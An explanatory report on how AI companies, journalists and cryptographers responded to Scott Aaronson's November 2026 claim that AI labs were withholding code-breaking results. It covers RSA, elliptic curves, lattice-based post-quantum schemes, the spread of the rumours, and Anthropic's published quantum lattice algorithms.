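# How AI companies and cryptographers responded to Scott Aaronson's November 2026 claim of undisclosed code-breaking results

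## What did Aaronson claim, and which kinds of encryption were in question?

In late November 2026 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that AI companies were almost certainly withholding results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat encryption and digital signatures. Banks, messaging services and software makers depend on a small number of encryption schemes, and within a day journalists were asking whether AI had broken them. On 30 November Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published four papers about one family of schemes. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that they also knew of other weaknesses, which they did not publish. These weaknesses are separate from the findings in the four papers, though the two are easily confused.

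Aaronson studies which problems quantum computers could solve faster than ordinary ones. He holds the Schlumberger Centennial Chair at the University of Texas, according to PostQuantum, a site about quantum security. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was spending a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, one of the companies concerned, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. Earlier in 2026 he had warned the security industry about quantum computers that break codes, and had told readers not to complain later that he never warned them. This history gave his November claim weight, but his field is the theory of computation rather than the design of encryption schemes, and he was passing on what other people had told him.

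### Public keys and the problems behind them

Two people who want to exchange secret messages can agree on a key beforehand and use it both to encrypt and to decrypt. This works for a pair of embassies but is impractical for a shop with a million customers it has never met. Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, solves this problem with a pair of related keys. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. In a similar way, the owner can sign a document with the secret key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the public key. When a browser connects to a bank, a signature shows that the site belongs to the bank, and a public-key exchange gives both sides a new shared key for the rest of the session.

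The two keys have to match, so in principle anyone can calculate the secret key from the public one. Cryptographers try to design the keys so that this calculation would take far too long to be practical.

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, relies on factoring being slow. The key's owner picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Small primes are easy to recover from their product. Anyone with a calculator can factor 3,233 into 53 and 61 by trying one divisor after another. A typical RSA key today contains a product of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and no published method can recover its primes in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Anyone who did recover them could work out the secret key in moments.

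In elliptic-curve cryptography, the other older family, the key's owner starts from an agreed point on a curve, repeats a fixed operation a secret number of times, and publishes the resulting point. Working out the number of repetitions is hard, and mathematicians call this the discrete-logarithm problem. Bitcoin's signatures belong to this family. Because this problem differs from factoring, a fast way of factoring would not automatically expose a Bitcoin key, as BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) noted. Which encryption schemes a discovery affects therefore depends on which problem it helps solve.

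Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because capable people have tried for decades to solve them efficiently and failed. That is good evidence, but a single new idea could still lead to an efficient solution.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known open conjecture in computer science, would not guarantee that public-key encryption is secure. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Finding a secret key is in NP because a computer can quickly test a candidate against the public key. If P equaled NP, a computer could also find the secret key quickly, so secure public-key encryption requires P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, called this condition necessary but not sufficient. One reason it is not sufficient is that P ≠ NP would establish only that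 the hardest problems in NP have no quick solution, and factoring is not known to be one of them. Another is that a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in most cases, whereas an encryption scheme needs nearly every randomly generated key to be safe. In the same post, Aaronson pointed to the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in how much cryptography can exist. In one of them, which Impagliazzo named Minicrypt, some encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not.

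Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in July, drew a fairly optimistic conclusion from this uncertainty. He thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is replacing its old public-key schemes with new ones built on less familiar problems. If those problems withstand AI attacks, people can trust them more. His exceptions were if AI undermines all the hard problems at once, or if the real world turns out to be Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible.

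### Quantum computers and lattices

The replacement was under way long before anyone worried about AI, because in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve both factoring and discrete logarithms. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break both RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms.

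No existing quantum computer can break the RSA encryption in use today. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) points out that RSA is still in use 32 years after Shor's discovery and that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer; he is not frightened by the prospect. Aaronson is more impressed by recent hardware. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he wrote that progress in 2025 had met or exceeded his expectations. Several kinds of machine now perform their basic two-qubit operations with better than 99.9% accuracy, which is around the level where, in theory, error correction can correct errors faster than they occur. He had begun to take the companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, according to America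 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracked the rumours. NIST set those dates before the rumours began.

NIST wants people to replace the old schemes in real systems with post-quantum cryptography, a process specialists call migration. Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers and phones, but are meant to withstand attackers who have quantum computers. The two NIST post-quantum standards that matter most here are ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both are based on lattices.

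A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on a sheet of graph paper, but the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions and grid lines that run at awkward angles. The puzzle is to take a point that has been moved slightly off the grid and find the grid point it came from. This is easy to do by eye on paper, but in hundreds of dimensions the known general methods take impractically long. The same puzzle can be written as algebra, in a form called learning with errors. The secret is a list of numbers, and the public key is a set of equations in those numbers, with a small random error added to each result. Anyone who can solve simultaneous equations could recover the secret if there were no errors, but each step of the usual method magnifies the errors until they obscure the answer.

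The equations can be unstructured or structured, and the lattice papers concern the structured kind. In an unstructured lattice every coefficient is independently random, so 500 equations in 500 unknowns involve 250,000 coefficients. In a fully structured lattice, a fixed shifting rule generates all the other rows from a single row of 500 coefficients, which makes keys much smaller and calculations faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fall in between, using a small table of structured blocks. The structure also adds algebraic regularity that an attacker might one day exploit, and people in the field knew this when they chose it. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalled asking why the designers did not simply accept larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him.

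### Breaks on paper and breaks in practice

A theoretical attack beats earlier methods on paper, for large enough keys, but nobody can run it against real systems. A practical attack is one that somebody could afford to run against systems in use. The gap between them can be enormous, because theorists measure a method by how its running time grows with key size, and nobody can work out from that growth rate alone how long a particular key will last.

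Suppose the best known attack on an encryption scheme takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and a researcher finds a new one that takes n^20. Theorists would rightly consider this a great discovery, because it replaces an exponential-time attack with a polynomial-time one. At n = 1,000, the number of steps falls from about 10^301 to 10^60. But a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would still need 10^42 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. At n = 100, the new attack is slower than the old one. A theoretical attack may also need a machine that does not exist, such as a large quantum computer. It can still be harmful, because later researchers often improve a method once they know it is possible, and because it removes part of the reason for trusting the mathematical problem the scheme relies on.

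Practical breaks often involve no new mathematics. America 2.0 gives two RSA examples. In 2012 researchers recovered the secret keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017 a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys turned out to make many of those keys practical to factor. Neither episode made factoring easier in general. AI has already contributed to similar results. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Google DeepMind researchers reported in November that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems, and an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. The engineer coordinated a lot of computing capacity and used no new algorithm. A 2,048-bit key has more than twice as many digits, and with known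 methods the work of factoring grows much faster than the number of digits.

A statement like "AI has broken RSA" might refer to a faster algorithm that nobody can run, a very large computing job, or one manufacturer's flawed chips. Only an affordable method of factoring ordinary 2,048-bit keys would justify the alarm such a statement causes.

### The post of 25 November

Aaronson (2026) published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on the afternoon before Thanksgiving to convey how quickly AI was settling old questions in mathematics and the theory of computing. He discussed encryption in three short paragraphs near the end. Most of the results he had described were lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can solve a given problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. He expected AI to find equally surprising new and faster algorithms, and he predicted, without giving a date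 or naming a system, that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems."

Aaronson said that people had been pressing him on the subject, and that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that the AI labs were withholding "one or more bombshells in that area."

The phrase "that area" is ambiguous. Its nearest antecedent is the prediction about breaking deployed cryptosystems, so a reader could fairly conclude that the labs had already broken one. But it could equally mean cryptanalysis in general, which would include a purely theoretical result. Aaronson did not say which he meant in that post, and much of the later trouble came from this ambiguity.

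He immediately added that, although he was confident that something existed, he was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and would remain so until he either saw details or heard directly from someone at a lab. This suggests that, as of 25 November, he had neither seen a result nor heard about one from anybody inside a company. He worried that exact statements had been garbled in retelling, as in a game of Telephone, and he did not want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumours.

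The only encryption scheme Aaronson named in the post was ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme that Bitcoin uses. He wrote that readers whose main worry was their Bitcoin wallet should look elsewhere for rumours about ECDSA, because he did not have what they were looking for. The post does not mention RSA or factoring. Aaronson also did not start the story. America 2.0 traces it to speculation on X in October and anonymous posts in November, and Aaronson later wrote that his only offence had been refusing to lie when commenters on the blog asked him directly.

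The claim was believable because of what AI had proved that month, which Aaronson recorded almost as it happened. On 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) reported the proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. On 20 November, as he described in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. On 23 November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*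 that the techniques looked similar. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. These results show that AI could solve problems on which specialists had spent their careers, and the hard problems of cryptography are of that kind. None of the results breaks a code, though, and proofs about how the primes are distributed have not made factoring any faster. There was also some evidence that the companies held results back for a time. BigGo Finance reports that OpenAI dated its VP ≠ VNP proof to 6 November, seventeen days before releasing it. It also reports that Aaronson had noticed that the several hundred results OpenAI released in October covered many fields but not cryptography, though the outlet is not a reliable source for what he said.

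### The post of 27 November

Two days later Aaronson returned to the subject in *Every call*, which is written as a telephone conversation over Thanksgiving dinner with an invented financial journalist named Rich Midwit. It is mostly a joke at the journalist's expense. Midwit confuses VNP with a VPN, the private-network software, and asks which cryptocurrencies to sell. But Aaronson's answer to him near the start is the most careful statement he made before anything came out, and it separates two claims that his earlier post had not clearly distinguished.

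Aaronson wrote that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, and that it "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He could say no more on the record. On 25 November he had been unsure of the nature of the bombshells, but by 27 November he knew enough about one of them to call it theoretical and expect its release soon. He did not explain what he had learned in between, or from whom. His reassurance covered only imminent danger, so the result could still give engineers a reason to change their plans for the next ten years.

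Aaronson had also heard "endless rumors and speculations" about further results at the labs, including some about breaks that, if genuine, would immediately put working systems at risk. He had no specific information about these that anyone could act on. He still took them seriously, because many earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs at the labs had turned out to be correct, and because he thought it would be astonishing luck if superhuman AI mathematicians found no weakness in any current protocol.

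Both reasons have some force, but not much. The rumours that had come true concerned theorems, which the companies were eager to publish and which anyone could then check. A company would have good reason to keep a dangerous break quiet, so a false rumour about one could circulate for a long time with nobody able to correct it. Aaronson himself had also warned that messages were changing as people passed them on. The argument from luck is better, since there are many protocols and only one has to fail. But it supports the expectation that AI will damage some scheme at some point, not the claim that a company already had a dangerous break in November 2026. Even a purely theoretical result of the sort he had just described would already count as minor damage.

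### What the headlines made of it

Press reports soon went further than Aaronson's post of 25 November. An article that BigGo Finance first published about seven hours after the post attributes to him the claim that OpenAI or Anthropic, or possibly both, may have found a way to factor large integers in polynomial time on classical (ordinary) computers. That is far more specific than the text of his post, in which he mentions only bombshells and says he does not know what they are. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the story soon became a rumour that AI had made a breakthrough in factoring, and that by the weekend Elon Musk had commented and people were warning that financial data might be at risk. America 2.0 lists a *Nature* headline from 26 November on whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption", and one from *The Guardian* two days later about revelations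 that could cause global chaos. The articles themselves were more cautious. *Nature* reported that it could not confirm the rumours, and *The Guardian* reported that no AI company had made a concrete announcement about encryption.

Aaronson's own claims, as of 27 November, were modest by comparison. He vouched for a theoretical result that put no deployed system in immediate danger, but would not specify what kind of result it was. He also reported rumours of something worse, which he declined to vouch for. He had not identified any scheme as broken, and the references to RSA and factoring did not come from him. His wording was partly to blame for the confusion, however. He predicted that algorithms would break deployed cryptosystems, then announced in the next paragraph that the labs had bombshells "in that area", so it was unsurprising that people connected the two. His later post corrected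 the impression, but it was a comic dialogue published the day after Thanksgiving, two days after the headline.

His two claims also differed in whether outsiders could test them. They could check the claim of a theoretical result by waiting to see whether it appeared soon, and Anthropic published the lattice papers three days later. The rumours of dangerous breaks came with no date, named scheme or named source, so nobody outside the companies could confirm or refute them. As of 27 November, the companies had not commented.

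## How did the companies and outside experts respond before anything was published?

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed silent through the Thanksgiving weekend. Wisevoter's *Scott Aaronson Says AI Labs Hold Crypto Breakthroughs* (2026) reported on Saturday 28 November that neither company had confirmed or denied having a breakthrough. On Monday 30 November, the day Anthropic released the lattice papers, Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that neither had commented.

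Neither company had issued a denial. It is unclear from the coverage whether they refused to comment or did not reply, since "yet to comment" fits both. A refusal would mean that someone at the company had read the question and decided not to answer, while an unanswered email over a holiday weekend means very little.

Google attracted less attention because rumours that named a company usually named OpenAI or Anthropic. The same coverage records no response of any kind from Google. But Google had been publishing in the area. In *AI Labs Are Sitting on Encryption 'Bombshells,' Top Scientist Warns*, Faisal (2026) dates Google DeepMind's report on two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA to 6 November. He adds that Google Research put six AI-generated mathematics papers online on 25 November, the day of Aaronson's first post, and that none of them contained a faster attack on encryption.

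The companies' silence was weak evidence that they had something to hide, though many people took it as a sign that they did. A company that denies only false rumours reveals which ones are true, so a careful company doesn't comment on any. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to keep quiet, since it was about to publish. It did have a real result, but nobody could have worked out from the silence alone what the result was, or that it did not concern RSA.

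The companies apparently said more in private. Faisal, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned on 26 November that AI-driven mathematics was threatening the encryption used across the financial system. Bailey said that the companies developing the latest models were themselves expressing concern that these "have become much stronger." This is the closest thing to a company response from those days, but it is second-hand, and the quoted words describe the models' general strength without mentioning a particular discovery. Faisal also reports that the Bank told financial institutions, for the first time, to prioritize updating their encryption. Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported that the Bank had urged speed at an industry roundtable.

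### The experts in *The Guardian*

The companies had issued no statement, so journalists asked academics for comment. The most widely repeated remarks came from *The Guardian*'s article of 28 November, which other outlets soon summarised, sometimes inaccurately.

The day before, the Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had suggested on *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, that AI companies might be keeping a result quiet, according to *Ai Labs Bombshell* (Cole, 2026). He said nobody yet knew what the recent run of AI proofs meant for encryption. AI had settled one famous question after another, yet nobody was discussing the problem "at the heart of protecting all our electronic secrets", by which he probably meant factoring. Some people, he said, were starting to wonder whether the companies had already solved it and hadn't told anyone because the consequences would be so large.

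Du Sautoy offered this as something people were wondering about, and he did not claim to have heard anything from inside a company. The gap may also exist because the models failed to factor large numbers quickly and companies rarely announce failures, or because there is no fast method to find. His guess was half right. Anthropic was keeping a cryptographic result quiet that Friday, but it concerned lattices rather than factoring.

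Another expert said that people should be ready for "something to pop up suddenly". ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי* (2026), an Israeli summary of the *Guardian* article, quotes this next to du Sautoy's suggestion, and the two are easy to confuse. But this expert was only advising people to prepare for a surprise, which would have been sensible even if every rumour had been false.

Steven Murdoch, a professor of computer science at University College London, responded to the mathematics. He said that people who had thought AI could not do interesting mathematics were "definitely wrong at this stage", and that it was no longer clear where the limit lay. He added that the move to quantum-resistant encryption was probably going to miss its target of around 2032 anyway.

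Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, was the calmest of the group. He thought it unlikely that any discovery would undo encryption "by the end of the week", though he also said that banks and governments needed to be agile in replacing their systems. The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) presented his first comment as a rejection of the idea that AI could break public-key cryptography. But that comment was about timing, and it didn't rule out a serious mathematical advance later.

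Aaronson also spoke to *The Guardian*. According to ynet, he told the paper of "well-attested rumours" that AI models had made breakthroughs on decades-old mathematical problems related to encryption. The News International attributes the same phrase to several researchers but describes a much stronger rumour, about algorithms that break public-key cryptography in polynomial time. A breakthrough on a related problem might not yield an attack, and Cole notes that the result could even be a proof that no shortcut exists, which would be good news for people who rely on encryption.

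### Reasons for and against belief

*MIT Technology Review* published the fullest attempt to weigh the rumour before the papers came out. Barlark's *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026), a satirical piece on a site written by a Claude model, pokes fun at the magazine's explainer for calling the rumour "probably" credible while reporting no evidence beyond rumours. The two judgements are compatible, because people often have good reason to think something has happened before they have direct evidence of it. But by then "the rumour" covered everything from an unspecified theoretical result to a working attack on the world's banks, and an argument for believing the first did little to support the second.

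The main reason to believe Aaronson's claim was the quality of the companies' mathematics. An AI that can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis might well find a factoring method that people have missed. Aaronson's sources also gave the claim some support, as did earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics that had turned out to be true. Reporters also cited two results that involve RSA directly, but these are less impressive than they sound in a headline.

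One was the 270-digit number that an Anthropic engineer factored in September with Claude's help, reportedly by coordinating computing capacity and without a new algorithm. This was a real achievement, since the work had to be split across many machines and kept running. But a 270-digit number has about 897 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work, according to the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the best published way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, and better organisation cannot make up that difference. If anything, the episode is slight evidence against the rumour, because a company that already had a fast factoring method in September would not have needed so much computing power, though Anthropic could have found one since.

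The other was DeepMind's work on 1,024-bit RSA. Faisal points out that the findings affect only these older keys, while banks and messaging apps use keys of 2,048 bits or more. The work shows that AI agents can contribute to cryptanalysis, but it is better evidence about what AI might do later than about what it had already done.

According to Barlark, most of the explainer's reasons for doubt were about consequences. Even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might need thousands of years on the best supercomputer. If it were faster but still slow, only a rich organisation could use it, and such an organisation would be unlikely to spend the money on reading ordinary people's Instagram messages. Much web traffic had already moved to post-quantum key exchange, and iMessage and WhatsApp do not rely on RSA. The explainer expressed more concern about hospital networks, air traffic control and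 other critical infrastructure, where old systems are hard to replace.

These points are reassuring about RSA, but they don't settle whether a company had found something. An app that does not use RSA may still depend on elliptic curves. Web traffic that has moved to post-quantum key exchange depends largely on ML-KEM, which is built on structured lattices, so a new result about lattices would matter for systems no longer threatened by factoring. Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, though, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

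People who sell security products were also doubtful. Christopher Smith, head of the post-quantum company Quantus, said there was no proof that anyone could solve factoring or discrete logarithms efficiently, Wisevoter reported. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, said the practical effect of a recent discrete-logarithm paper on elliptic-curve cryptography was "exactly zero". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said on 28 November that it saw no immediate threat to its clients' assets. Smith's scepticism is more telling because his company stands to gain if people lose faith in older encryption, whereas Ledger and Coinbase have customers to reassure. But all three could speak only about published work, not the unpublished results that were rumoured.

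### RSA-2048 and P versus NP

Over the weekend the rumour became more specific: an AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, the version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Its origin is unclear. According to Wisevoter's timeline, Aaronson mentioned rumours of fast factoring in a comment on 24 November, the day before his post. If so, he played a small part in spreading the factoring rumour, though his posts of 25 and 27 November do not contain it. However, Wisevoter was rewriting another outlet's report, and it does not indicate that Aaronson vouched for the rumour.

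Elon Musk gave the rumour a far larger audience. The News International's *Elon Musk weighs in on rumors of AI lab breaking RSA-2048 encryption* (2026) built a story around his comment. According to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026), Musk said he too was hearing such rumours "from a few people". He offered no evidence. So many people were repeating the claim by then that hearing it from a few of them did not support it further, unless they had learned of it independently.

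On Monday morning Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that its experts were intensively reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, Tangermann reports, citing Reuters. His article is headlined with a warning that RSA "may have been cracked", but the agency gave no view on whether the claim was true, and a security agency has to look into any alarming claim it receives. The announcement still made the rumour sound more official. It also came at a tense time, as the agency had raised its assessment of the threat to IT systems earlier that month.

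Anyone who had broken RSA-2048 could have proved it without revealing how, by publishing the two secret primes behind a public key whose primes nobody else knew. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Nobody did this. America 2.0, which tracked the claim, rated the evidence "low" on 28 November on a four-step scale. A published method or a statement from a lab would have raised the rating to "mixed". A check by outside cryptographers, or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key, would have raised it to "credible". A rating of "confirmed" required breaks of full-size keys that others could repeat. The scale is a better guide to what the public knows than to what is true, because a company with a dangerous method would have strong reasons to publish neither the method nor a demonstration.

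The rumour about P versus NP circulated alongside the one about RSA. America 2.0 records posts claiming that someone had proved P = NP, while in other versions a solution was only close. The rumour may have arisen because both companies had just proved the similarly named VP ≠ VNP. A proof that P = NP would threaten encryption, but nearly all specialists expect that P ≠ NP, and a proof of that would not threaten it.

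The two rumours are connected, because Cole's hopeful possibility, a proof that factoring has no fast method, would also settle P versus NP. Factoring answers are quick to check, so if they can't be found quickly, P cannot equal NP. A lab with such a proof would have solved the best-known open problem in computer science and would have strong reasons to announce it.

America 2.0 answered both rumours most directly, saying that no lab had published a factoring algorithm and that the labs' published results were theory about other problems. Aaronson had already said that the one result he had specific information about posed no imminent danger. By Monday, people with direct knowledge of Anthropic's work were speaking too. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer and creator of the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, called a forthcoming Anthropic paper "very significant" but no threat to RSA, according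 to Newsroom America. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a US government source had told *New Scientist* that the work was theoretical, and that Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, said it would not threaten today's encryption.

These answers carried more weight than anything said over the weekend, but they concerned only Anthropic's paper. They could not rule out that another company, or Anthropic itself, had a separate result about RSA. Tangermann wrote that it was unclear whether the coming announcement was related to the rumours. Many readers understandably assumed that the paper was the only undisclosed result.

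### How the news came out

Anthropic lost control of the timing on Sunday 29 November, the day before it published, when Steve Weis, one of its engineers, posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. The link led to the page for the group's first statement, where visitors found only a notice that it "has not been published yet."

People got excited because an Anthropic employee had pointed to a little-known panel of eminent cryptographers that was evidently about to make a statement. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, described a "steady stream of speculation on social media" about AI labs breaking cryptography. According to Barlark, Weis then explained that the group had no official link to Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement. His clarification, which may have been accurate, did little to calm people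 because the empty page still promised a statement.

On Monday, Kobeissi wrote on X that he had seen Anthropic's unreleased paper. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that, by his account, the result seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude. The same day, anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. Their account shifted attention from RSA to the schemes meant to replace it, but they did not specify whether the discovery posed an immediate threat or how easily anyone could use it in practice.

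A paper's title reportedly leaked after Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano cryptocurrency, posted a cryptographic hash of it and Michael DeBono recovered the title by guessing, with help from AI.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. This makes hashes useful for proving that you knew something before you revealed it. You can publish the fingerprint today and the text next week, and anyone can then run the function on the text and check that the result matches the fingerprint.

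The weak point is that anyone can hash a guessed title and compare the result with the published fingerprint. A match leaves practically no doubt that the guess is right, and finding one doesn't require breaking the hash function. The secret is therefore only as safe as the title is hard to guess. Titles of research papers are not very hard to guess, because they are short and follow the habits of the field, and in this case rumours had already narrowed down the subject. Suppose a title has eight places to fill, with 30 plausible words or phrases for each. A computer that tests ten billion fingerprints a second, which is within reach of a good graphics card, would get through all 656 billion or so combinations in just over a minute. Language models are good at suggesting plausible titles to test.

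Hoskinson could have prevented it by adding random text to the title before hashing it. If he had added 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, anyone who guessed the title would still have had to guess which of about 3.4 × 10^38 possible endings he used. At ten billion attempts a second, trying them all would take around 10^21 years. He would have had to keep the random text secret until he was ready to prove what he had known, and then publish it with the title. If he had posted it next to the fingerprint, anyone could have added it to each guess, and the search would again have taken about a minute.

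## What did Anthropic publish on 30 November?

Late on Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers, including the one whose title DeBono had guessed. The title he guessed began *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices and Module Lattices of Small Rank*. Huxiu's *Anthropic发布四篇格密码学论文* (2026), a long Chinese account of the episode, lists the published title with an extra word at the front, "Galactic". Computer scientists call a method galactic if it beats its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Anthropic probably added the word between draft and publication, since the leaked title lacked it.

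In a short announcement on X, Anthropic credited the results to an internal research version of Claude that it has not released. The main result is a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically faster than any known method on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which means that it is faster only for keys far larger than any in use. Otto (2026) points out in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that at today's key sizes the algorithm is much slower than existing attacks, which are themselves far too slow to be a practical threat.

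The four papers run to 541 pages. By Huxiu's count they divide as follows.

| Subject | Pages | Main theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithms for lattice problems, including structured ones | 283 | 81 |
| Which problems are at least as hard as finding short vectors | 114 | 24 |
| Two lattice problems that are equally hard when errors are small | 95 | 19 |
| A public-key encryption scheme built on a lattice problem | 49 | 8 |

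Anthropic also released formal proofs of all 132 main theorems. AI models wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Checking them all takes a little over an hour on 12 processor cores.

The checking was useful because fast quantum algorithms for lattices have a poor record. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have found a polynomial-time one. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had shown that the algorithm itself could not work, so repairing the argument would not help. Lean would reject a faulty argument of that sort, but it cannot check whether the theorem in the Lean file is the same as the one in the paper, as Richard DeMillo pointed out in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).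 Anthropic acknowledges this in the files it released and leaves readers to compare the two. That is much less work than refereeing 541 pages, because readers need the definitions and statements but can skip the proofs.

Anthropic had published cryptanalysis by Claude before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, Anthropic's researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither finding affected a system in use. The November result is more serious because it concerns the problems underlying schemes that NIST has standardised and browsers already use.

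### What "quasi-polynomial" means

A quasi-polynomial running time is n raised to a power that increases slowly as n grows, such as n^(log n). It grows faster than a polynomial running time, such as n^3, where the power is fixed, but slower than an exponential one, such as 2^n.

With logarithms to base 2, log n is about 10 when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is a million. At n = 1,000, n^3 is a billion, n^(log n) is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^301. At n = 1,000,000, n^3 is 10^18, n^(log n) is about 10^120 and 2^n has more than 300,000 digits. On large problems, a quasi-polynomial method therefore behaves much more like a polynomial one than an exponential one.

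The best earlier methods for these lattice problems took exponential time or close to it. Shortly before Anthropic's result, slightly faster attacks had appeared that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats these attacks as separate from Anthropic's result, which needs a quantum computer and offers a much larger speedup in theory.

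A structured lattice of the kind ML-KEM uses has a degree, n, which is the size of each structured block, and a rank, k, which is the number of blocks. CIRG gives the running time of Anthropic's algorithm as n^(poly(k) · log n), ignoring some smaller factors, where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank is fixed and the degree grows, the running time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. But the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, because poly(k) is in the exponent.

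The result also holds only for one family of structured lattices, those built on power-of-two cyclotomic rings, but the NIST lattice standards all use this family.

### Winning on paper and losing in practice

As an invented example, suppose the old attack on some scheme takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^(400 + (log2 n)^2). Neither formula is an estimate for a real scheme.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack | Cheaper |
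|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^77 | 2^464 | Old |
| 1,000 | 2^300 | 2^499 | Old |
| 1,720 | 2^516 | 2^516 | About equal |
| 10,000 | 2^3,000 | 2^577 | New |

The new formula grows far more slowly, but it has a fixed overhead of 2^400 at every key size. Theorists leave such overheads out when they compare growth rates. At n = 1,000, the new attack takes about 2^199 times as many steps as the old one. It is faster only above roughly n = 1,720, and at that size both attacks take about 2^516 steps, more than anyone could ever carry out.

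The new method does not weaken the keys in use as long as it takes more computation than the old one at those key sizes, because attackers can already use the old one.

A higher rank makes the attack even harder. In another invented formula, the attack takes 2^(k^3 · (log2 n)^2) steps, where k is the rank, or number of blocks, and n is the size of each block. With two blocks of size 256, that is 2^512 steps. Doubling the total size from 512 to 1,024 raises this only to 2^648 if each block doubles in size, but to 2^4,096 if the number of blocks doubles.

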